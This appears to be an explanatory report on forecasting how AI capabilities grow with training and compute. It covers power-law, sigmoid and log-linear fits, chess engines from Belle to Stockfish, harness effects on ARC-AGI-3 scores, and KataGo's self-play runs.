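# Forecasting how AI capabilities change with training: systems that do not learn, narrow learners and open-ended systems

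## Three kinds of AI system and the curves they might follow

An AI system's capability is how well it does something that people can measure, such as winning games, answering exam questions or predicting the next word of a text. Most current systems get their capability from training, a procedure that gives the system examples or lets it try things out, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it (its parameters) so that its output scores a little better. If people measure the system repeatedly during training, they can plot its capability trajectory, the curve of a measured capability against training steps, training compute or calendar time. Forecasters fit a formula to the measured part of this curve and use it to predict how the curve will continue.

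*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) traces curves of this kind back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's measurements of forgetting in 1885. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labour needed per aircraft fell by the same fraction each time a factory's total output doubled. The most recent examples are scaling laws, formulas that give performance as a function of compute, model size or data. Developers fit them to small training runs and use them to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat.

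### The three kinds, and what people expect of each

A pocket calculator is a fixed-function system. Its makers fixed its behaviour when they built it, so it adds no better after a million sums than it did on the first day. A system that once learned, but whose parameters its developers have since frozen, is also fixed-function. The capability curve for such systems is usually expected to be flat.

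A narrow learner learns one task, or one fixed set of tasks, under a fixed objective. A spam filter, for example, learns to sort mail the way its users would. People expect its capability curve to rise and then level off, because there is a limited amount to learn about a fixed task.

An open-ended system keeps producing new things or new tasks that an observer can learn from. One example is Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It sets its own sequence of tasks and stores the skills that worked in a library for later use. The capability curve of such a system should keep rising, because there is always more to learn.

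These expectations are hypotheses, and each could fail. A system that does not learn may still perform better on a faster computer. A narrow task may be so large that no affordable training run comes close to exhausting it. A system that sets itself new tasks may run out of interesting ones.

The borders are also less firm than the definitions suggest. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved through self-play, learning from games against copies of itself. Its rules and objective never changed, so it is a narrow learner by the definitions above. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, nevertheless count it as open-ended, though narrow, because their definition requires only that a system's products be both novel and learnable to an observer. Successive versions of AlphaGo kept finding play that surprised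 human experts and that the experts could learn from. The two labels lead to opposite guesses about the curve, so a long self-play run is a fair test of which label is more useful.

### Where language models fall

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, in the simplest case from a fixed body of text. During that training it counts as a narrow learner, because it has one objective and one dataset. Afterwards it looks more like a fixed-function system. Deep Learning with Python describes the usual practice, in which developers freeze the parameters after a separate training phase and use that version from then on. But "narrow" is an odd word for a language model, because predicting text well draws on arithmetic, law, chess openings and much else.

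Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model cannot be open-ended. The model learned the distribution of its training text, so that distribution must be learnable, and an observer who also learned it would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. The argument depends heavily on the observer. Hughes and colleagues concede that a human reader, who forgets, could go on being surprised by a broad enough model for a lifetime. They also raise two objections to their own argument. Developers retrain models periodically on new data, some of it from the models' interactions with people, so the dataset is not really fixed. And a model's output depends on the text a user gives it, so a model could in principle keep combining old ideas in new ways indefinitely if something outside it checked the results.

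*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also argues that open-ended discovery needs evidence from outside the model, such as a sensor reading, a failed experiment or a theorem checker's verdict. More human text may add little if the model already represents what is in it. On this view, the source of the evidence matters more than the type of model.

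Current training practice supplies some of that evidence. Developers now follow the text phase with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This doesn't settle whether the model is a narrow learner or an open-ended system. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model went several times through a fixed collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. A checker judged the answers, but nobody added new problems, so the model was again a narrow learner. The case for calling language models open-ended is strongest for a larger system made up of a developer, its users and a series of models, each trained partly on what the earlier ones produced.

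### What runs along the horizontal axis

Two people can disagree about whether a curve is flattening because they have plotted it against different quantities. A training step is one adjustment of the model's parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Researchers sometimes report it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Within one run, compute rises in proportion to steps if every step uses the same amount, but a step takes more compute with a larger model or a larger batch of examples. A curve plotted against calendar time also reflects everything else that changes from year to year, including budgets, chips and ideas.

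Research on learning curves also considers the amount of data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, use "learning curve" only for performance on unseen examples plotted against the size of the training set, and call the record of a single run a "training curve". Novikov distinguishes between data, iterations and resources, and argues that calling a curve exponential or power-law is meaningless unless one specifies the axis.

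A training curve follows one system as it improves, whereas each point in a trend across systems is a different system, perhaps with a new design, different data and a different harness (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test). The trend can therefore keep rising even if every system's own curve levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) model this mathematically in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They multiply several S-shaped curves with staggered midpoints, one for each technology, and prove that the product grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then flattens. If AI progress works this way, the trend will continue only as long as new technologies keep arriving, and a single system levelling off is little evidence of when they will stop.

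### Three families of curve

Researchers most often fit a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

L is the loss, a measure of error for which lower is better, and C is training compute. E is the floor that the loss approaches. The constant a sets the size of the gap above the floor, and b sets how fast the gap closes. With b = 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.05), about 0.89, and so removes about 11% of what remains. Halving the gap takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase, compared with a fourfold increase when b = 0.5. Plotted on linear axes, a power law with a small exponent soon looks flat. A reader may mistake this for a plateau (a stretch of training in which measured capability does not rise), even though each tenfold increase still removes the same share of the remaining gap.

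Novikov derives a power law from a very simple learner, which meets situations one at a time and masters each the first time it occurs. If there are 100 equally common situations, the learner has mastered about 63% of them after 100 encounters and over 99% after 500. This is an exponential curve, and it levels off as people expect of a narrow learner. Suppose instead that some situations are common and a long tail of others are rare, so that the k-th most common occurs with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)). The same learner's unmastered share then falls as a power of the number of encounters. The exponent is β/(1+β), which is one half for β = 1 and one third for β = 0.5.

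A narrow learner facing a long enough tail of rare situations would keep improving for as long as anyone could pay for its training, so slow, steady improvement is no evidence that a system is open-ended. Novikov also finds that two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, which makes it practically impossible to infer how a system works from its curve. His learner is crude. It has either learned a situation or it has not, and learning one never helps it with another, whereas generalisation between situations is much of what makes language models interesting.

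For a measure with a maximum, such as a pass rate (the share of attempts at a set of problems that are judged correct), researchers often prefer a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues use this form:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. At compute C_mid, the system has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness. With B = 1, the system has made 9% of the gain at a tenth of C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid; with B = 2, it has made 1% and 99%. Far above the midpoint, the remaining gap shrinks almost exactly as a power law. Far below it, the gain grows as a power of compute and carries little information about A, so early data are a poor guide to the ceiling.

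The log-linear law is the plainest of the three:

P(C) = p + q·log₁₀(C)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, q, to performance. The formula has no ceiling, so it cannot hold forever on a bounded scale. A system that scores 40% and gains 15 percentage points per tenfold increase reaches 100% after four such increases and cannot score any higher.

The family a curve belongs to depends on whether the horizontal axis shows compute or time. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute each year as the year before. Plotted against time, the log-linear law becomes a straight line, and the power law with b = 0.05 becomes an exponential decline in which the gap shrinks by 11% each year. None of these formulas covers growth in which better systems speed up their own improvement.

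All three also assume that more training never makes a system worse. Viering and Loog collect cases in which a learner gets worse with more data, and conclude that no single formula fits all learning curves. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for conventional machine-learning methods, calls a curve well-behaved if it always improves and its improvement steadily slows. It finds that curves break this pattern more often than earlier work had suggested.

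### Elo ratings

Games need a measure of their own, because a player's results depend on the opponent. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a relative strength score in which the difference between two players gives the expected win rate, with a draw counting as half a win. If the difference is d points, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

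A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%.

Elo has no maximum, so it suits the log-linear law. If tenfold compute adds 200 points, doubling the compute adds about 60, whatever the player's current rating. But ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. A program that has played only its own earlier versions can gain hundreds of points without anyone knowing how it would do against other opponents, and its rating can't be compared with a human grandmaster's.

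### Why a curve levels off

A score can level off because the measure has a ceiling, even while the system keeps improving. If a program's win rate against a fixed opponent gradually rises to 99% and stays there, its Elo rating may still be climbing, since leads of 800 and 1,000 points produce almost the same win rate. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models' scores on a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate while the underlying loss still improves. A measure can also produce an S-shaped curve by itself. Novikov points out that a learner whose error falls exponentially will appear to follow a logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, if each attempt is marked only as right or wrong against some cut-off.

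A ceiling can also mean that the system has mastered the task. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, so more training cannot improve it. Similarly, even a perfect text predictor would have some loss, because many sentences can continue in several ways.

The remaining possibility is that the training method has reached its limit although better performance on the task is possible. A textbook case is gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters, when it uses random samples of the data and steps of constant size. The error falls exponentially and then settles at a level proportional to the step size. The curve looks just like mastery, but with smaller steps the error would settle lower. Khatri and colleagues found something similar in a language model. When they changed one training recipe to compute the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the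 fitted ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The problems and the marking were the same, so the method had set the lower ceiling.

Telling these ceilings apart requires giving the same system a harder test or trying a different method on the same task. If neither changes the ceiling, mastery is the likely explanation, though an untried method could still overturn it. Waiting sometimes helps too, because a flat stretch is not always a ceiling. In 1899 the psychologists W. Bryan and N. Harter reported that people learning telegraphy stopped improving for a time and then improved again. Novikov explains such a plateau as a hidden reorganisation of the skill, from letters to words and then from words to phrases. He adds that averaging over several learners or skills can create a plateau that appears in none of the individual curves.

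### Testing a forecast

An out-of-sample test checks a fitted curve against results that were not used to fit it. For example, a researcher might fit a formula to the eight smallest of ten training runs, predict the results of the two largest, and compare the predictions with the actual results. Viering and Loog recommend splitting curve data into fitting and test parts for the same reason that one tests a learner on unseen examples: a formula with adjustable constants can match quirks of the points used to fit it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares formulas on the data they were fitted to, on random held-out points, and on points at the far end of the range. Random held-out points mostly have fitted points on every side, so they test interpolation, but forecasting requires extrapolation.

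Curves that fit the same scaling data almost equally well can give very different forecasts, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits*. They generated artificial scaling data and searched for every power law with a floor that fitted the data within 1% of the best possible fit. When two of these curves were extended to 300 times the training range, their predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 74.6-fold. On four sets of real training runs, predictions from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve differed between 14-fold and 146-fold. Better software would narrow this second spread, because part of it came from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit. Software alone cannot remove the problem, though, because the two curves in the artificial example disagreed even though both were within 1% of the best fit.

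The same weakness can lead a developer to choose the wrong training method. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two methods, one better at small scale and the other at large scale. Power laws fitted to small runs predicted a crossover between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops of compute (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations), but it came between 200 and 300. The curves followed the general trend reasonably well, but one became inaccurate before a tenfold extrapolation and the other before a thirtyfold one.

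Some forecasts do match later results. Khatri and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours stayed close to the extended curve. This is evidence for the method, but the extrapolation was only twofold, compared with 300-fold in the artificial example. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) states that any error in the exponent widens the forecast's uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. A forecast for ten times the compute therefore deserves much more trust than one for a thousand times the compute, even when both come from the same curve.

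Trends across systems are harder to test because there are so few data points. Ge and colleagues used data on 15 leading models from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizon of AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR had fitted an exponential to the data, while Ge and colleagues multiplied two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for trained reasoning. Their average squared error was smaller, 204 against METR's 340. But their formula has more adjustable constants and the two groups fitted their curves by different criteria, so Ge and colleagues do not treat the comparison as rigorous and call continued exponential growth plausible. Both fits used every available point, so none were left to test them. The two forecasts stay close until about July 2026 and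 then separate, so choosing between them will require data from models released after that date.

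## Chess programs and other systems that do not learn

A hand-coded chess program chooses a move by searching through every legal move, every reply, and so on, down to some depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula in which its programmers have assigned values to features such as material and king safety. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move, to find the move with the best guaranteed score. Most programs use alpha-beta search, a version of this procedure that skips lines of play that cannot affect the answer.

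Nothing that happens in one game changes how the program plays the next, so it is a fixed-function system. It gets stronger only if someone gives it a faster computer or more time, or edits the code. A faster computer alone can make a large difference. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that Chess 4.5 played at strong amateur level on a supercomputer in 1976, but was more than 200 Elo points weaker on its usual machine, which was ten times slower.

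### What an extra ply was worth to Belle

Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is one turn by one player. Hsu and colleagues estimate that searching one ply deeper takes a sixfold increase in search speed on average.

At Bell Laboratories, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a machine that only played chess. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine*, Belle could search four plies at first and eight by 1978, and in 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of chess master.

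Thompson measured how much the extra plies improved Belle's play by having copies of the program play each other at different depths. In his first experiment, published in 1982, each copy played 20 games against a copy that searched one ply deeper, over depths from 3 to 8 plies. The deeper copy was stronger by 246 Elo points on average. He and Condon then had copies searching 4 to 9 plies all play one another, with 20 games per pairing, and each ply added 217 points on average. Searching one more ply requires a sixfold increase in speed, so Belle's rating rose with the logarithm of hardware speed, by roughly 85 to 95 points per doubling.

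Accounts differ on whether the gain shrank with depth. Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, write that it tapered off seriously beyond 8 plies. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) found no shrinkage in the first experiment and only a slight hint of it, from 6 plies onwards, in the second. Heinz also argued that 20 games are far too few to tell. By his formula, a copy that scores 15 points out of 20 has a true expected score between 56% and 94% (with 95% confidence), a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points.

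Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, so he ran a larger experiment with Fritz 6, a commercial chess program. Versions of Fritz whose search depths differed by one ply played seven matches, 14,650 games in all. The 7-ply version was 169 points stronger than the 6-ply version, the 9-ply version 118 points stronger than the 8-ply version, and the 12-ply version only 84 points stronger than the 11-ply version. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains shrank as depth increased, but not exactly how fast.

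The deeper version lost roughly a tenth of its games at every depth. As depth increased, draws replaced wins, rising from 31% of games in the shallowest match to 52% in the deepest. A rising share of draws shrinks the measured Elo gap even if the deeper version rarely loses. Some of the diminishing returns may therefore come from how easily strong players can draw at chess.

Earlier experiments may have failed to show diminishing returns for another reason. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted that extra plies brought shrinking gains in Othello and checkers, while a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring roughly 80%. They argued that chess programs of the time made so many mistakes, over such long games, that the program searching deeper always had plenty to exploit. Heinz doubted that their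 evidence would hold up under rigorous statistical testing.

### Forecasts of a machine champion

The best-known early forecasts were personal predictions rather than extrapolations from curves. Hsu and colleagues recall that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion before 1967. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought, a machine from Hsu's group, beat one in a tournament that same year. *Chess and Informatics* recounts a more accurate forecast by David Levy, an International Master, who bet $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4.5 to 1.5, although the program won one game, the first that any computer had won against a master.

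Thompson extrapolated from his measurements and calculated very roughly that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title. Hsu's group made a more explicit forecast after Kasparov beat Deep Thought in 1989. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher, and the group allowed another 200 points because he had studied the machine's games. Closing the 550-point gap would take three more plies if each ply kept adding about as many points as before. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second. Each extra ply requires about six times as many, or 216 times as many for three plies, so the group concluded that matching Kasparov would take at least 150 million positions a second.

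The group's next machine, Deep Thought 2, is a partial out-of-sample test of this rule. It searched 3 to 5 million positions a second, four to seven times as many as Deep Thought, enough to search about one ply deeper. At 200 points per ply, the original 350-point gap should have shrunk to between 130 and 190 points. Hsu and colleagues put the actual gap at about 200, which is close. But they had also given the new machine more chess knowledge, which the rule ignores, so speed alone may have added less than the rule predicts.

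Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records. Its designers had planned for an effective speed of around 1 billion positions a second, well above the forecast threshold. The win fits the forecast but is a weak test of it, because a single match has few games and Deep Blue also had a much more elaborate evaluation function. The forecast also gave a speed but no date. An early plan to have a machine with a thousand chess processors ready by 1992 proved too ambitious for a team of three.

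Forecasts that playing strength would reach a limit were less accurate. Hsu and colleagues report that the tapering they saw in Belle's results did not appear when faster machines arrived, and that Deep Thought played well above the level Belle's curve predicted for its speed. They offer several possible reasons, including that Belle's design was not optimised for higher speeds and that later programs searched promising lines more deeply than others.

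Jim Gillogly, who wrote the program TECH, estimated in *Limitations of brute-force programs* (1981) that its theoretical limit was about 13 plies, even with about 400,000 processors in parallel. Less than twenty years later, Heinz was running 12-ply matches with the program Fritz on ordinary PCs. The two depths are not strictly comparable, because Fritz cut many lines short and extended others. This change in search method is also why the limit failed as a forecast for chess programs in general.

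### Better code and faster hardware

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compared the gains from better algorithms with the gains from better hardware in six areas, including chess. Algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. On those figures, a forecaster who tracked only hardware would miss between a third and a half of the total improvement.

Chess allows a more direct comparison, because one can run a new program with an old computer's resources. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a study on the forum LessWrong, tested Stockfish 8, a version of a leading free chess engine, in this way. The program was rated about 3,400 at full strength, and still played at about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a PC processor from 1997. The study estimates that it would have dropped to Kasparov's level on a 100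 MHz 486, a PC available in 1994. If so, the hardware for a machine champion was on sale three years before Deep Blue's win, but nobody had yet written the code. The comparison with Kasparov is the least certain part, since ratings from games between engines may not carry over to games against people.

The reverse experiment runs an old program on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* explains why published ratings can't replace this experiment. One widely used list rates Stockfish 14 at 3,745 and also includes Fritz 5.32 from 1997, but Fritz's rating comes from old hardware. The difference between the two ratings therefore reflects both better code and faster computers.

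The two experiments can give different estimates of how much code matters. If an old program gains less and less from each doubling of speed, there may be no affordable computer fast enough for it to match a new program, even though the new program could match the old one with a small fraction of the hardware.

### Stockfish's learned evaluation

For most of its history, Stockfish used an evaluation function that experts had written by hand and then tuned through large numbers of test games. In August 2020, its developers added a small neural network that could do the same job, and they kept the alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. In effect, it learned to estimate the result of a moderate search without running that search.

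The new version of Stockfish beat the old one by 93 Elo points over 60,000 games played with one processor thread and short thinking times. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version examined about half as many positions a second. Its better evaluation therefore more than made up for its slower search.

In a second test, with eight threads and twice the thinking time, the lead was 89 points over 40,000 games, about the same as in the first test. As in Heinz's matches, draws hid part of the change. They rose from 45% to 61% of games, while the new version went from 2.8 wins per loss to 4.8.

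The network also gave developers a new way to improve the engine. Stockfish's developers credit much of the gain in version 14 to better network design and training, and put that version at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a top engine five years earlier. By August 2023, when the developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether, that evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

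Stockfish still does not learn from the games it plays. All its learning happens before release, and each released version is as fixed as Belle was. But anyone forecasting the next version now has to consider how its developers will train the network, as well as how they will edit the search and how fast computers will become.

### A language model with frozen weights

A released language model with frozen parameters (also called weights) resembles a chess program that does not learn. Its measured capability can still change a great deal with the harness and the amount of computation it uses to answer.

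ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran the model at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

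| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, more reasoning usually helped, though the model did worse at low effort than with none. The last two steps, from high to xhigh and from xhigh to max, added only 4.5 and 3.4 points. The apparent ceiling in the 60s was a limit of the model and harness together, since the same model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none. A forecaster who saw only the Standard scores might reasonably have attributed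 that ceiling to the model alone. The Provider Adapter scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer show whether extra reasoning helps.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest the same effect.

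OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness measures a model properly. OpenAI argues that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so a test that discards it handicaps them, a bit like making a chess program throw away its analysis after every move. ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that is the same for every company's models, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores, and a comparison between models mainly requires that both ran on the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement is 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large.

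### What "flat" means for a fixed system

The performance of a system that does not learn stays flat when plotted against past use. The chess program Belle, for example, was no stronger after 300 test games than before them. Performance can rise steeply when plotted against search speed or money spent at the time of use. A plot against calendar time usually shows successive versions of the system.

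Whether a system's capability stays the same with use also depends on what one counts as part of the system. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in a compact shorthand it had devised. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze-like game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Its parameters were frozen throughout. If the harness deletes such notes and programs after each game, the next game starts from the same level, but if it keeps them, the model and harness together might improve with use even though the model itself does not change.

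Forecasting a chess engine's rating requires estimates of the computation it will use per move, the rating gain from each doubling of that computation at the depth the engine will reach, and the gain from new code and training. Adding up these effects is risky because each can change the others. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns from deeper search depend partly on the quality of the evaluation function. The gain per doubling measured on one version may therefore not hold for the next.

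For a language model, the corresponding inputs are the harness, the reasoning setting, the computation that users can afford and the training that goes into the next model. Training compute and computation during use can partly replace each other, at a rate that researchers have measured in board games. When the harness changes, researchers have to retest the old model on the new harness to tell how much of a higher score comes from the new model.

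## A six-year self-play training run in the game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever occupies or surrounds more of the board wins. KataGo is a free Go program that learns by playing against itself. Volunteers have kept its current training run going since November 2020, and its developers publish each new network, so anyone can see how a narrow learner improves over six years.

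### The self-play loop

KataGo's training repeats four steps (play, record, train and replace) that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The neural network being trained takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program plays games against itself and chooses each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game. Each simulation follows moves that have a high probability or have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the program averages the result into its estimates for the moves that led there. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

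For every position, the program records the position itself, the share of simulations that went to each move (π) and the eventual result of the game (z). Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's predicted result and p(m) is the probability it gave to move m. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search result. The third keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks of particular games.

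The updated network then replaces the old one and generates the next games. In KataGo, a new network first has to pass a quality check, and all the steps run at the same time (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Training therefore pushes the network towards better moves than it would have picked by itself, and the improved network makes the next search better.

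### AlphaGo Zero and the first KataGo runs

AlphaGo Zero's published curve starts from random play and reaches that rating of 5,185 after 40 days. The network had 40 blocks (small groups of layers). The previous version of AlphaGo, which had combined self-play with training on human games, had a rating of 4,858, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The gap of 327 points implies an expected score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) records that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player. The curve stops at day 40, so it doesn't show where the method would have levelled off.

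Few groups could afford to repeat such a run. DeepMind's main run of AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess, took about 41 years of processor time spread over 5,000 specialised chips. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street designed KataGo to learn with much less computation. Among other changes, he made the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game, because a win or loss gives it only one noisy piece of information per game. In a week on about 30 GPUs, KataGo reached the level of a strong professional or slightly better. Wu estimated that this took a fifth of the self-play computation that Leela Zero, an earlier free program, had needed. He warned that he had not tested his techniques in long runs, and that some of them might need to be removed late in such a run.

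### Plateau and jumps in the 157-day run

KataGo's third major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020 and included 157 days of training, mostly on about 46 GPUs. The developers started with a 6-block network and repeatedly moved to larger ones. KataGo's training history gives ratings based on tens of thousands of test games, in which the search examined 1,200 positions per move. On this scale, which has an arbitrary zero point, the 6-block network was rated −1,184 after less than a day, the 15-block network 512 after 7.5 days, and the 20-block network 1,293 after 38.5 days.

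The smaller networks were still improving when larger ones replaced them in self-play. With further training, the 10-block network gained another 580 points and the 15-block network another 423.

KataGo's graph of the run has a logarithmic time axis, and its most abrupt jumps come at the end. The 40-block network reached a rating of 1,687 on day 117 and then stopped improving, with ratings of 1,698 on day 129, 1,680 on day 136.5 and 1,690 on day 145.5. The developers then divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, by 3.5, and by day 150 the rating was 1,788. They then halved the learning rate, and by day 157 the rating was 1,919. The network had gained 229 points in under twelve days, almost as many as the 281 it gained in the seventy days from day 47 to day 117.

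The plateau therefore came from the training method, as in the textbook case of gradient descent with constant steps, and not from the limits of a 40-block network. The developers also experimented with outside data during the last 40 days, with mixed results. Those experiments may have contributed to the flat stretch, but the developers are confident that the lower learning rate caused the final jumps.

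The final 40-block network was rated 626 points above the 20-block network of day 38.5, and the ratings allow a rough breakdown of that rise. By day 145.5, further training had raised the 20-block network by 246 points. The 40-block network was then 151 points ahead of it, and the learning-rate cuts added the remaining 229. So about 40% of the rise came within one architecture (a network's size and internal design) before the cuts. Even that share may be too high, because by then the 20-block network was learning from games played by larger networks.

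### Extending the 20-block curve

A forecast made on day 38.5 could have used the log-linear law, the pattern in which Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, the search time or the size of the network. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, writes that many games follow this pattern. He advises anyone extrapolating KataGo's rating to plot it against the logarithm of the amount of data.

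Between days 15.5 and 38.5, the 20-block network had ratings of 959, 1,073, 1,176, 1,269 and 1,293. With t as days of training, the best-fitting log-linear law is

Elo = −65 + 859·log₁₀(t)

or about 259 points per doubling. The formula comes within 7 points of all five ratings. The table extends it to later days and compares it with the ratings that followed.

| Day | Forecast from the 20-block curve | 20-block network | 40-block network |
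|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 | 1,375 | 1,346 | 1,406 (day 47) |
| 64.5 | 1,489 | 1,413 | 1,510 |
| 78 | 1,560 | 1,455 | 1,554 |
| 117 | 1,711 | 1,529 | 1,687 |
| 145.5 | 1,792 | 1,539 | 1,690 |
| 157 (after learning-rate cuts) | 1,821 | 1,645 | 1,919 |

On day 117, after a threefold extrapolation, the forecast was 182 points too high for the network it described. It was only 24 points too high for the 40-block network, although it used no data from that network. Someone who followed only the best rating in the run would have concluded that the log-linear law was holding well, but the run stayed near the line because the developers had enlarged the network.

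The amount of training data is a better measure of learning here than the number of days. Larger networks take longer to play each game, so the run produced about 40% less data per day after day 38.5 than in the fitted period. The names of the network files record the total amount of data, which allows the same fit against data instead of days. That fit predicts 1,629 for day 117, still 100 points too high for the 20-block network. The slower supply of data therefore explains only part of the error, and the network was also gaining less from each doubling of data than before.

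The log-linear law fails in a different way when fitted to the 40-block network's ratings from day 47 to day 117. It gives 1,746 for day 145.5, which is 56 points too high, and 1,769 for day 157, which is 150 points too low. The forecaster would have needed to know when the developers planned to cut the learning rate.

For forecasting a single network, "narrow learner" is a more useful label for a self-play system than "open-ended system". Self-play can supply stronger opponents for as long as the network improves, which is a reason to expect its strength to keep rising. But the 20-block network's improvement slowed even though stronger networks were supplying its games. It had plenty of new material, so what limited it was how much a network of that size could learn from the material at that learning rate.

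### The public run

The public run, kata1, began on 28 November 2020 from the end of the 157-day run. Volunteers generate the games on their own computers. By early 2024 they had contributed 59.7 million training games, and the run had produced 732 networks. KataGo's website later listed 73.6 million games. The added games are about 19% of the later total and less than a third of a doubling, so even a log-linear law that held perfectly would predict only a small gain from them.

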